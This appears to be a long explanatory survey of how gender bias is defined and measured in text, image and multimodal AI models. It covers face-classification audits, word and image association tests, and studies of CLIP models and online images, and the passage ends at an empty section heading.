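# Gender bias in language, vision and multimodal models: which methods carry over, and which failures are shared

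## What does gender bias mean in a language model, a vision model and a model that uses both?

Gender bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model treats or depicts people according to their gender. Natural language processing (NLP), which deals with text, and computer vision, which deals with images, have studied it largely separately. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) still described the two literatures as separate. This separation has since become awkward for researchers who want to test or repair models that combine text with images, because they have to know whether a method that works on text also works on images.

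### How these models represent words and pictures

All the models in question work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that represents a word, a sentence or an image, and training arranges these lists so that similar things lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats two embeddings *a* and *b* as arrows from a common starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

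cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An encoder is the part of a model that turns text or an image into embeddings.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for text and one for images, trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between mismatched images and captions in the same batch. A user can then classify a new photograph by checking whether its embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a doctor" or "a photo of a nurse". The training objective does not distinguish evidence that someone is a doctor from other traits that are common among people in pictures captioned "doctor", such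 as gender.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In a common design, an image encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and produces an embedding for each. A connecting network converts those embeddings into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model processes the image and text as a single sequence.

Text-to-image models work in the other direction. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which guide a second network as it removes random noise step by step to produce an image. Mandal (2024) explains in *Auditing Imbalance and Bias in Deep Neural Networks for Multimedia Content Analytics* that early public versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model of this type, used CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP's embedding of "nurse" leans towards women, that bias is present before image generation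 begins.

### What researchers count as bias

The word "bias" covers several problems, and papers do not always specify which one. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 NLP papers on bias and found that they often had vague motivations and measurements that matched those motivations poorly. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), which covers 304 papers, also criticizes many definitions for addressing only one of the ways gender bias appears. It helps to distinguish four of these ways.

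Stereotyped association is a model's tendency to link a gender with a trait or role. The standard text example comes from Word2Vec, an early set of word embeddings, in which subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer". In an image example, Lee and colleagues used CLIP to search a collection of face photographs. The top three results for "photo of a smart person" were all men, and the top three for "photo of a dumb person" were all women. Three pictures per query are too few to measure much, but larger tests look for the same pattern.

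Unequal accuracy means that a system makes more mistakes about one gender than another. A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to has this fault if it links "his" to "the doctor" more reliably than it links "her". A face classifier has it if it mislabels women more often than men.

Under-representation is simpler to define, but it is less obvious in text. Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sports-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, found too few women in both of the image-and-text datasets they examined. They also found that people describing someone playing a sport used names such as "tennis player" or "surfer" more often for men and boys than for women and girls. The text therefore identifies female athletes as athletes less often than male ones, even when they are in the picture.

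The remaining kind of bias is demeaning or sexualised depiction. Lee and colleagues reproduce five captions that different annotators wrote for one photograph of a woman in a wetsuit, walking a dog and carrying a surfboard. One annotator called her a "sexy lady". Two others called her a man, which is inaccurate and very likely also reflects a stereotype, so the categories overlap. For images, Mandal cites research from 2010 in which a web image search for a nationality plus "girl" or "woman" returned mainly sexualised pictures.

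Biased systems can also be distinguished by the harm they cause. A system causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a demeaning way or fails to recognise it, and allocational harm when it leads to an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs and loans. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) classes unequal accuracy as allocational and stereotyped association as representational. This seems too simple, because a classifier that calls a woman a man has misrepresented her but has not yet denied her anything. Allocational harm follows when somebody acts on the system's output. It can be serious in face recognition, where the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed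 a mistaken match.

Researchers also disagree about where to measure bias. Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's internal representations, measured for instance by the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "woman". Extrinsic bias is bias in behaviour on a task, measured for instance by how often a captioning system describes a male nurse as a woman. Lee and colleagues report a dispute over whether intrinsic bias needs fixing. Several studies have found that bias in embeddings does not always affect the tasks that use them, and some gender information is useful, so removing it can make a model worse. Others reply that nobody understands these networks well enough to guarantee that a biased embedding will stay harmless. Given the studies' findings, an intrinsic score alone is a weak basis for predicting behaviour, but it deserves more attention in CLIP than in a standalone model because developers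 build other systems on CLIP's embeddings.

### Gender Shades and the problem of unequal accuracy

The best-known study of gender bias in vision, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested how accurately commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified photographs of faces as "male" or "female". In a 2015 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nine such algorithms had already all done worse on female faces than on male ones.

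Existing test sets were of little use for finding out which women the errors affected. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection of faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments ranked high for gender parity and whose populations differ widely in skin tone. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Annotators labelled each person's perceived gender based on name, title and appearance, so the label may differ from the person's gender identity.

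The tests, run in April and May 2017, gave these error rates in percent:

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A customer who saw only the first column would not have known what the other columns show. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the sample but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Skin tone alone does not explain this, since Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, and gender alone does not explain it either.

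Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs might explain the errors, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The cause is harder to establish. None of the companies had described its training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru allow that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

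The numbers in the table are out of date. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse: Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.37% on darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, had one of 22.50%. The contrast suggests that public exposure contributed to the improvements, although five companies are a small sample. According to The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI*, the improvements came mostly from training data with a wider mix of skin tones, genders and ages.

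Later audits also covered a different task, face recognition, which involves deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined demographic effects in this technology for NIST. A false positive here is a match between two different people. Women had higher false positive rates than men across algorithms and datasets, though the gap was smaller than the gap by race, according to the summary of the study reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019). NIST (2019) noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate in searches of one face against a large database, so accuracy does not require such gaps. In the related task of estimating a person's age, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that demographic disparities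 were shrinking among the newest algorithms.

### Why language research began elsewhere

Early work on gender bias in NLP focused on stereotyped associations. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (2016) showed that word embeddings can produce the analogy in its title. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), introduced in 2017, measures whether one group's words lie closer than another's to a set of attribute words, such as words about careers.

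The data probably explain much of the difference. A face dataset consists of individuals with labels, so a natural measure of bias is how often the system labels each group correctly. The embedding of "programmer" doesn't represent a particular person, so there is no correct gender to compare it with and no error to count. Bias therefore has to be measured through the word's associations with other words.

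This division of labour was never complete. Mandal describes a 2015 study that compared image search results for occupations with US labour statistics and found that the pictures exaggerated existing imbalances. In *Gender bias in image labeling systems*, Lockhart (2020) criticised both sexist labels and subtler forms of bias in software that generates descriptive labels for pictures. By then, vision researchers had taken up the language researchers' question and needed methods for answering it.

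### Gender in a sentence and gender in a photograph

Methods made for text rely on the fact that English marks gender through a small number of separate words, a property that photographs lack. In Lee and colleagues' example, "the woman is shopping", replacing "woman" with "man" changes the gender but keeps the grammar and the rest of the meaning. Gender is just as easy to remove, since "weak girl" can become "weak person". Swapping the gendered word gives researchers a matched pair for testing a model, and removing gender gives them a neutral sentence for training it.

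A photograph has no such word to replace. Viewers read gender from hair, clothing, make-up and facial hair, which are mixed up with age, culture, pose and lighting. In an example that Lee and colleagues reproduce, a model had to fill the gap in a sentence about a pictured person, and the background affected the probability of "shopping" more than the person's gender did. Changing the person but keeping the shop therefore deals with only part of the problem. Blacking out the face or blurring the whole figure hides some of the cues, but it produces a picture unlike any the model normally encounters, and the model may respond to that difference.

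A sentence can say that someone is intelligent, but a picture has to suggest it with props such as spectacles or a book, which carry stereotypes of their own. Pictures of people also nearly always show something about skin tone and approximate age, which writers usually leave out. Lee and colleagues think this omission may explain why NLP has studied gender more than other attributes, because gender is the one that is easy to find in ordinary text.

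Changing only the gender in a text can be difficult. Swapping "woman" for "man" works in short English sentences about shopping, but it turns "the woman is pregnant" into a different kind of statement. In Spanish or German, the articles and often the adjectives have to change as well. Even so, a reader can list every word that changed in an edited sentence, whereas nobody can list every difference between two photographs of different people.

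### A survey of both fields

In *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025), Bartl, Mandal and colleagues make the most direct comparison of the two literatures. They review methods for detecting and reducing gender bias in text models, vision models and models that combine the two. They find conceptual parallels between these strands of research and trace how researchers adapted NLP methods for computer vision.

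According to Lee and colleagues' earlier survey, language and vision research both distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic bias. Both also group remedies by whether they act on the data before training, on the training procedure, or on the finished model's output.

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) borrowed WEAT from NLP and applied it to CLIP, where they found stereotyped associations with occupations and with descriptions of character. *VisoGender* (2023) adapted the templated structure of two NLP pronoun tests, WinoGender and WinoBias, to images. In its simpler task, the image shows a single person and the model chooses the pronoun in a phrase such as "the doctor and her / his stethoscope". Mandal, Little and Leavy also wrote the 2025 survey with a fourth researcher, so they are partly describing a trend they belong to. But *VisoGender* took the same approach, and so do Lee and colleagues,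 who ask what hinders the extension of text methods to images.

NLP researchers increasingly draw on theories of gender from the social sciences. In their survey, Bartl and colleagues also recommend these theories to vision researchers, who still mostly sort people into male and female.

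## Do tests built for word associations work on images?

WEAT, the association test for word embeddings, is a good case for studying what carries over from language to vision, because researchers have adapted it from words to sentences, photographs and models that combine text with images. The arithmetic has hardly changed, but the inputs have changed a great deal, and they are the weakest part of the image versions.

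### From reaction times to word embeddings

WEAT is adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. People taking an IAT sort words or pictures into categories as quickly as they can. In the gender-career version, they might use one key for male and career words and another for female and family words, then repeat the task with the pairings switched. The assumption is that people sort faster when the concepts sharing a key are linked in their minds, so the difference in speed between the two pairings measures the link.

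An embedding has no reaction time. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017, therefore replaced speed with cosine similarity. They needed two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (say, career and family words). Each target *w* gets a score:

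*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

A positive score means that *w* lies closer, on average, to the career words than to the family words. The effect size *d* then compares the two groups of targets:

*d* = [mean of *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − mean of *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*] / [standard deviation of *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) over *X* and *Y* together]

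These formulas don't require the embeddings to come from words. Suppose *A* and *B* are pictures of careers and families. Two photographs of men score 0.10 and 0.06, and two photographs of women score −0.02 and 0.02. The men average 0.08 and the women 0, a difference of 0.08. Dividing that difference by the sample standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.0516, gives a *d* of about 1.55. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

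A large *d*, such as 1.55, means that the two groups overlap little, but the gap between them may still be tiny. If all four scores were ten times smaller, *d* would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too. A large *d* also does not establish that the result is more than chance. Researchers check this with a permutation test, which regroups the targets in every possible way and counts how often a regrouping produces a difference as large as the real one. Four pictures can form a "male" pair and a "female" pair in only six ways, one of which is the real grouping, so the *p*-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

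Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text, and reproduced a range of biases known from the IAT. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) summarises the gender result as showing that words such as "executive" lay closer to male names and words like "man" and "boy", while words such as "home" lay closer to female ones. Caliskan and colleagues also pointed out that some associations of this kind accurately reflect how men and women are distributed across careers. WEAT can detect an association but not whether it is false or unjust.

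### From words to sentences

GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding. Later language models such as BERT give a word a different embedding in each sentence, so a test of these models needs sentences. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. They put each WEAT word into templates such as "This is …" or "… is here", which they called "semantically bleached" because the templates add almost no meaning. They then applied the WEAT formulas to the embeddings of the whole sentences.

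May and colleagues' results for gender and careers differed sharply between older and newer models. On the sentence version of the test, an encoder that averages GloVe embeddings had an effect size of 1.74, and two other older encoders, InferSent and GenSen, scored 1.69 and 1.63. Among the newer models, BERT scored 0.08, GPT scored 0.35 and ELMo scored −0.38, and none of these results was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of tests, May and colleagues also found that some of the older encoders linked women's names with incompetence, even in sentences that did not mention a job.

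May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models had less gender bias, because a positive result is evidence of bias but a null result may only mean that the test failed to detect it. Other results suggested that the test was not working as intended. Associating men with mathematics and women with art should give similar results to associating men with science and women with art. In BERT, the *p*-value was 0.00001 for the mathematics version and 0.14 for the science version. In GPT, it was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suspected that the templates were less neutral than they looked, or that cosine similarity was a poor measure for these encoders.

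*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) argued that SEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT. Part of its evidence is that four of six tests showed no significant bias in a debiased version of BERT. This is weak evidence against SEAT, because successful debiasing would give the same result. The paper's other observation, that SEAT scores change erratically when the templates contain more context, is stronger evidence.

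### From words to photographs

Many of the words and word parts that a language model processes have meaning by themselves, but a single pixel can't represent a concept such as "career". In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) therefore compared embeddings of whole images. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) keeps the WEAT formulas for *s* and *d*.

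Finding pictures to stand in for the words was harder. Searching Google Images for "pleasantness" mostly produced cartoons and pictures of the word itself. Steed and Caliskan instead searched for the individual words in each IAT category, such as "father", "uncle" and "boy" for male, and collected about five pictures for each word. They chose people and objects against plain backgrounds where they could, and for the "family" category they accepted only pictures with equal numbers of men and women. The gender tests used 40 pictures of men, 40 of women and 21 for each attribute.

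They tested two image models from 2020, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on the 1.2 million web images in ImageNet without using its labels. Both models associated men with careers and women with families, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.62 in iGPT and 0.74 in SimCLRv2. Only iGPT associated men with science and women with the liberal arts, at 0.44; SimCLRv2 scored −0.10, which was not significant. People taking the corresponding IATs average 1.1 and 0.93, but only the direction of these figures is comparable with that of the models, because an IAT score describes how a person responds, while *d* describes how a single model arranges a set of embeddings.

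So the test does work on images, in that it can detect a familiar stereotype in a model trained without captions. Steed and Caliskan also checked for false positives, which earlier work on embedding association tests had not done. They shuffled the pictures from a test about flowers and insects into 1,000 random groupings, and 1.2% were significant at the 0.01 level, about as many as expected by chance. Of the 15 human biases they tried to reproduce, eight appeared in at least one model. Several of the failures came from tests with fewer than ten pictures per group, so they may be due to the limitation illustrated by the four-picture example.

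### From separate models to joint ones

ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two models from 2019, process a picture and text together. Their embedding of "lawyer" can change with the picture beside it, so the researcher has to decide which pictures to use. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) built three tests around this choice, under the names Grounded-WEAT and Grounded-SEAT.

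The first test pools pictures of men and women doing each job and measures whether "man" and "woman" still have different associations with the job words. Ross and colleagues found that they did. With images from Google, the effect sizes for gender and occupation ranged from 1.55 to 1.82 in ViLBERT and from 0.91 to 1.12 in VisualBERT, depending on whether the embeddings were of words, sentences or words in context.

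The second test gives the model visual evidence against the stereotype. When the target is "woman", the pictures beside "lawyer" and "teacher" show only women doing those jobs, and when it is "man", they show only men. Pictures of female lawyers did little to weaken the association between lawyers and men. The effect sizes barely changed, ranging from 1.64 to 1.81 in ViLBERT and from 0.79 to 1.14 in VisualBERT.

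The third test keeps the gender word fixed and swaps pictures of one gender for pictures of the other, to see how far the association depends on the picture. Its results are less clear and do not settle on their own where the bias comes from. Ross and colleagues conclude in their main text that the bias comes mostly from language, but in the caption to their results on Google images they attribute a significant role to vision. With pictures from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images used in training ViLBERT, the test also gave very large occupation effects in that model, between 1.80 and 1.94.

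CLIP needs a different approach because its text and image encoders work separately. In *Multimodal Bias* (2023), Mandal, Little and Leavy collected 1,260 photographs of men and women from search engines, using searches from nine world regions. They used CLIP to match each photograph to one of 100 occupations and one of 308 personality adjectives, then ran WEAT on the chosen labels. "Beautician" and "housekeeper" together made up 43% of the occupations CLIP assigned to women, and "feminine" made up 30% of the adjectives. The most common occupation for men was "chief executive officer", although "hairdresser" came third.

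The WEAT effect size for occupations is 1.47 in the study's table but 1.96 in its text. For adjectives the two figures are 0.94 and 0.21, so the effect can safely be called large for occupations but not for adjectives. The scores for individual occupations also tracked US statistics. Jobs more strongly associated with men tended to have higher median salaries (a correlation of 0.68), and jobs more strongly associated with women tended to employ a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.78 in absolute value).

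These numbers come from applying WEAT to words in CLIP's text encoder, so they don't measure its image embeddings. The photographs only determined which words to include. The score that Mandal and colleagues compared with salaries is *s* for the name of an occupation, which doesn't depend on any photograph. The label counts are better evidence about how CLIP handles pictures, because they come from matching an image to a word.

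### A test of 131 CLIP models

Most of these studies tested one or two models, which makes it hard to know what causes the differences between models. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, covering 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. They ran 26 association tests on each model, giving 3,406 effect sizes.

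Targets in the tests could be either images or text, and so could attributes, which gave four combinations. A cross-modal test, which mixes images and text, might measure whether photographs of women lie closer to pleasant words than photographs of men do. This is possible in CLIP because its image and text encoders share one embedding space, and it avoids the intermediate step of labels that *Multimodal Bias* used.

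All 26 tests measured pleasantness. Besides gender, they covered race, age, flowers against insects, and musical instruments against weapons. Following earlier research, Ghate and colleagues treated a closer link between women and pleasant things as the expected stereotype, so a positive *d* means that the model linked women more closely than men with pleasant things. The gender test doesn't measure career associations, so a model could score zero on it and still place "engineer" much closer to men.

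Other studies confirm that gender bias about occupations can occur without a matching bias about pleasantness. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) ranked occupations by how strongly word embeddings linked them with each gender, but found no clear difference in the positive or negative associations of male and female names. In VisualBERT, Ross and colleagues found occupations linked with gender in the usual direction, while two of the three versions of their pleasantness test favoured women, at −0.66 and −0.74 on a scale where positive values favour men. A model can therefore associate women with pleasantness and still leave them out of the science and management categories.

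Of the 3,406 effects, 78.9% went in the direction Ghate and colleagues expected. The average effect was 1.34 for flowers and insects but 0.36 for gender, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so individual CLIP models differed a good deal. The direction could also depend on the combination of text and images, most clearly in the age test, where older people scored as more pleasant in pictures and younger people scored as more pleasant in text. A text test is therefore a poor substitute for an image test, even on the same model.

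Ghate and colleagues used a regression to test whether training dataset, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters predicted the differences in effect size. The dataset was the strongest predictor. For most other dataset families, effect sizes were 0.31 to 0.61 higher than for Conceptual 12M, a collection of 12 million image-caption pairs. The increase was largest for the Data Filtering Networks family, whose developers used neural networks to select image-caption pairs that would make CLIP perform better. For CommonPool and DataComp, which also rely on quality filters, the increases were 0.40 and 0.36. Architecture and number of parameters made no significant difference.

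The study's conclusion that filtering for performance goes with more bias deserves some caution when applied to gender. Only six of its 26 tests concern gender, while eight concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. The regression estimates one average shift per dataset across all the tests, so a dataset that made CLIP associate flowers more strongly with pleasant things would raise the "bias" figure even if CLIP's associations with women and men stayed the same. The choice of baseline also matters, because Conceptual 12M stands out as low, perhaps because its makers replaced people's names with a placeholder, while the uncertainty ranges for the other datasets overlap. LAION, which its makers filtered with CLIP, scored 0.33, not far below DataComp.

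Ghate and colleagues also compared each model's scores with its accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. More accurate models had larger effects on the flower and instrument tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. For gender, the significant correlations were negative, at −0.51 for photographs of people compared with words and −0.27 for text alone. More accurate models shifted pleasantness towards men, which the study describes as a possible new stereotype. But because the average effect favoured women, such a shift at first narrows the gap.

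### Do vision transformers have more gender bias?

The null result on architecture seems to contradict *Biased Attention* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023), which concluded that vision transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional neural networks do. Convolutional networks, an older design, build up an image from small neighbouring regions, while vision transformers can relate every patch of an image to every other patch from the start.

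In their main experiment, Mandal and colleagues trained models to recognise four occupations, using two versions of a photograph collection. In the balanced version, half the people in each occupation were women. In the skewed version, 90% of the chief executives and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and schoolteachers were women. They tested both sets of models on balanced photographs and used the difference in accuracy as their measure of bias, because a model that ignores gender should lose little accuracy from skewed training. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.11 for four convolutional networks and 0.17 for four transformers.

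They also used the Image-Image Association Score, an image-only variant of WEAT. It averages *s* over pictures of one occupation, with pictures of men and women as the attribute sets, and does not divide by a standard deviation. The table gives the sum of the absolute scores for the four occupations. A higher total means a stronger gender association.

| Faces in the test pictures | Training photographs | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
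|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Skewed | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Visible | Balanced | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Blacked out | Skewed | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Blacked out | Balanced | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Transformers scored higher in three of the four conditions. Mandal and colleagues think that a transformer's wider view lets it pick up gender from more parts of the picture, such as clothing. When they compared two convolutional and two transformer image encoders inside CLIP, the transformers' predictions were again more concentrated on a few occupation labels, but the difference was smaller. For women, the top three labels made up 59% of predictions with transformers and 52.5% with convolutional encoders.

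A difference in training complicates the main comparison. Mandal and colleagues retrained only the last two blocks of layers and the classifier in the convolutional networks, but eventually retrained the whole model for the transformers. The transformers therefore had more freedom to absorb the skew in the photographs, which could produce the same result even if architecture made no difference. The two groups also overlapped: ResNet152, a convolutional network, lost 0.18, more than two of the four transformers and the same as a third.

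The two studies measure different things. *Biased Attention* measures how strongly a model learns a link between gender and occupation from deliberately skewed training data. Ghate and colleagues test which features of finished CLIP models correlate with associations about pleasantness. Only 17 of their 131 models had convolutional image encoders, and they required a *p*-value below 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, dataset size and one architecture family would have been significant. Even so, their estimates for vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, were almost identical, at 0.06 and 0.07 above the reference group. The training data look like the better place to start when choosing a CLIP model. Architecture may still matter when training a small classifier on skewed photographs, but establishing that would take an experiment with matched training.

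A comparison between transformers and convolutional networks can also easily pick up differences in how the models were trained. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) applied iEAT to transformers layer by layer and found that those trained to tell images apart had fewer social biases in their later layers than those trained to generate images, though the two kinds had similar numbers in their early layers.

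### How much depends on the pictures

May and colleagues found that near-identical tests could give different results for text. Steed and Caliskan's results show the same problem for images. Their first set of pictures, taken from ordinary search results, contained unequal numbers of people from different racial groups. Their second set had equal numbers of Black and White men and women. With the second set, iGPT's career association rose from 0.62 to 0.81, while its science association fell from 0.44 to exactly zero. The model and the attribute pictures had not changed, so whether iGPT associates science with men depends on which men and women are in the photographs.

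Breaking the results down by race makes a single gender score look even less informative. iGPT linked White men with careers much more strongly than it did White women (0.97), but the difference between White men and Black women was not significant. White women scored as more pleasant than White men (0.79), while Black women and Black men did not differ significantly. Steed and Caliskan suggest that Black people may have been too rare in the training images for the model to represent them well.

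Better stimuli help somewhat. Ghate and colleagues replaced the original pleasant and unpleasant items with words and images that people had rated for pleasantness, using the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated of each. The variance of the effect sizes fell by 34% for text-only tests but by only 4.8% overall. A pleasantness rating also doesn't guarantee that a picture is neutral about gender. The pleasant set contains lakes, dogs and rainbows, but also two pictures of babies. A model that links women with babies could therefore score women as more pleasant, and the test would then partly measure the family stereotype.

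Words can be placed in a plausibly neutral sentence template, such as "This is …". May and colleagues doubted how neutral this template is, but anyone can read it and change it. Photographs have no equivalent, and Steed and Caliskan's plain backgrounds remove only some of the distractions. Ross and colleagues considered using pictures that give no evidence for either gender, such as a male and a female teacher together. They judged that such pictures would be hard or impossible to find for many categories, and unlike the pictures that models process in use.

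Ross and colleagues could build only two of their gender tests from two standard collections of captioned photographs, because the collections contained too few people in counter-stereotypical roles. They eventually collected 10,228 images, mostly from Google. For a text test, a sentence such as "the woman is an engineer" takes a few seconds to write, however rare it is in the training data.

Photographs also carry information that is not about people. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* traced many of the biases in early layers, including those about skin tone and weight, to simple properties such as pixel brightness. These layers had not yet formed any concept of a person. The study does not show that gender scores have the same cause, but iEAT can report a "social bias" where the model is responding to light and dark. Sentences have no equivalent of brightness,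 so this problem arose only when the test was applied to images.

### Do the scores predict what a model does?

Despite these defects, an association score would be useful if it predicted biased behaviour. The best-known evidence in NLP comes from *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), in which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and compared WEAT scores with bias in two tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech. They found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages, and urged researchers to measure bias in the task itself. May and colleagues had already raised the possibility that SEAT scores do not predict biased behaviour.

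In vision, a small check by Steed and Caliskan supports the same conclusion. They took iGPT's association scores from a middle layer, which gives the best embeddings for recognising objects. The final-layer features, which iGPT uses to predict the next pixel, contained very little significant bias. Steed and Caliskan then gave iGPT ten artificial faces, five male-looking and five female-looking, and had it complete each picture below the neck eight times. A bikini or low-cut top appeared in 52.5% of the completions for female faces, and a suit or other career-specific clothing in 42.5% of those for male faces. Ten faces are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that size is unlikely to be an accident, and the low bias in the final layer would not have predicted it.

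*Biased Attention* provides more mixed evidence. Overall, both the loss of accuracy from skewed training and the Image-Image Association Score showed more bias in transformers than in convolutional networks. But with faces blacked out, convolutional networks trained on balanced photographs had an association score of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for those trained on skewed ones. A measure of learned stereotypes should be higher after skewed training. Mandal and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including that the networks focus poorly when the face is missing, but say they are not sure. Each run used only five pictures of men and five of women per occupation, so the choice of pictures may also have contributed.

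The large CLIP study does not fill this gap, despite its title. It uses "downstream performance" to mean how accurately a model classifies and retrieves images, and does not record whether errors fall more heavily on women or whether the model assigns women different jobs. Lee and colleagues also cite a study that found WEAT unsuitable for models combining vision and language. An association test on images can therefore suggest where to look for stereotypes, but a developer needs to test the captions or search results themselves to learn how a captioning or search system treats women.

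## Where does the bias come from, and do models exaggerate it?

An association test can show that a model links men with careers, but not how the model acquired the link. Training data are the obvious explanation, and Ghate and colleagues' comparison of 131 CLIP models also suggested this. But this doesn't settle how skewed the data are, or whether models copy the skew or make it worse. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's outputs link gender and a concept more strongly than its training data do.

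### Gender in online pictures and online text

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) found in *Online images amplify gender bias* that images on the web are more skewed by gender than text is. They studied 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour". In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each word and paid annotators to judge the perceived gender of every face, which gave each word a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 2,986 words that had Word2Vec embeddings trained on Google News, they also measured whether the word lay closer to a group of female words or a group of male ones.

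Words broadly leaned towards the same gender in text and pictures, with a correlation of 0.5, but the associations were stronger in pictures for both genders. Pictures also showed fewer women overall, with an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for text. For the 685 occupations that also appear in US labour statistics, the average was 0 in text, 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in pictures. Text therefore understated men's share of these jobs by about as much as pictures overstated it.

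However, the comparison mixes two kinds of score. An image score of 0.5 means that three-quarters of the faces are men, but a text score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a proportion. It is calculated from distances between embeddings, rescaled so that the most female word scores −1 and the most male word scores 1. Guilbeault and colleagues got the same result with other ways of rescaling, but their experiment with people is cleaner evidence because it doesn't use embeddings.

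In that experiment, 423 people in the United States each looked up 22 occupations. One group uploaded a picture of each from Google Images, another uploaded a written description from Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Annotators marked the uploads as female, male or neutral. The pictures were more strongly gendered than the descriptions, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

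Participants also rated which gender they associated with each occupation. The picture group gave stronger gender associations than either of the other groups. The average difference was small (0.06), but it was much larger for some occupations. "Model" scored −0.32 among people who had read descriptions and −0.62 among people who had looked for pictures. On an Implicit Association Test about science and the liberal arts, the picture group showed more bias than the control group, but not significantly more than the text group (*p* = 0.09).

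CLIP and text-to-image models learn from the same kinds of web pages that appear in search results, although the results themselves are not a training set. Vision models may therefore be trained on more skewed data than language models are.

### How well training data predict a model's bias

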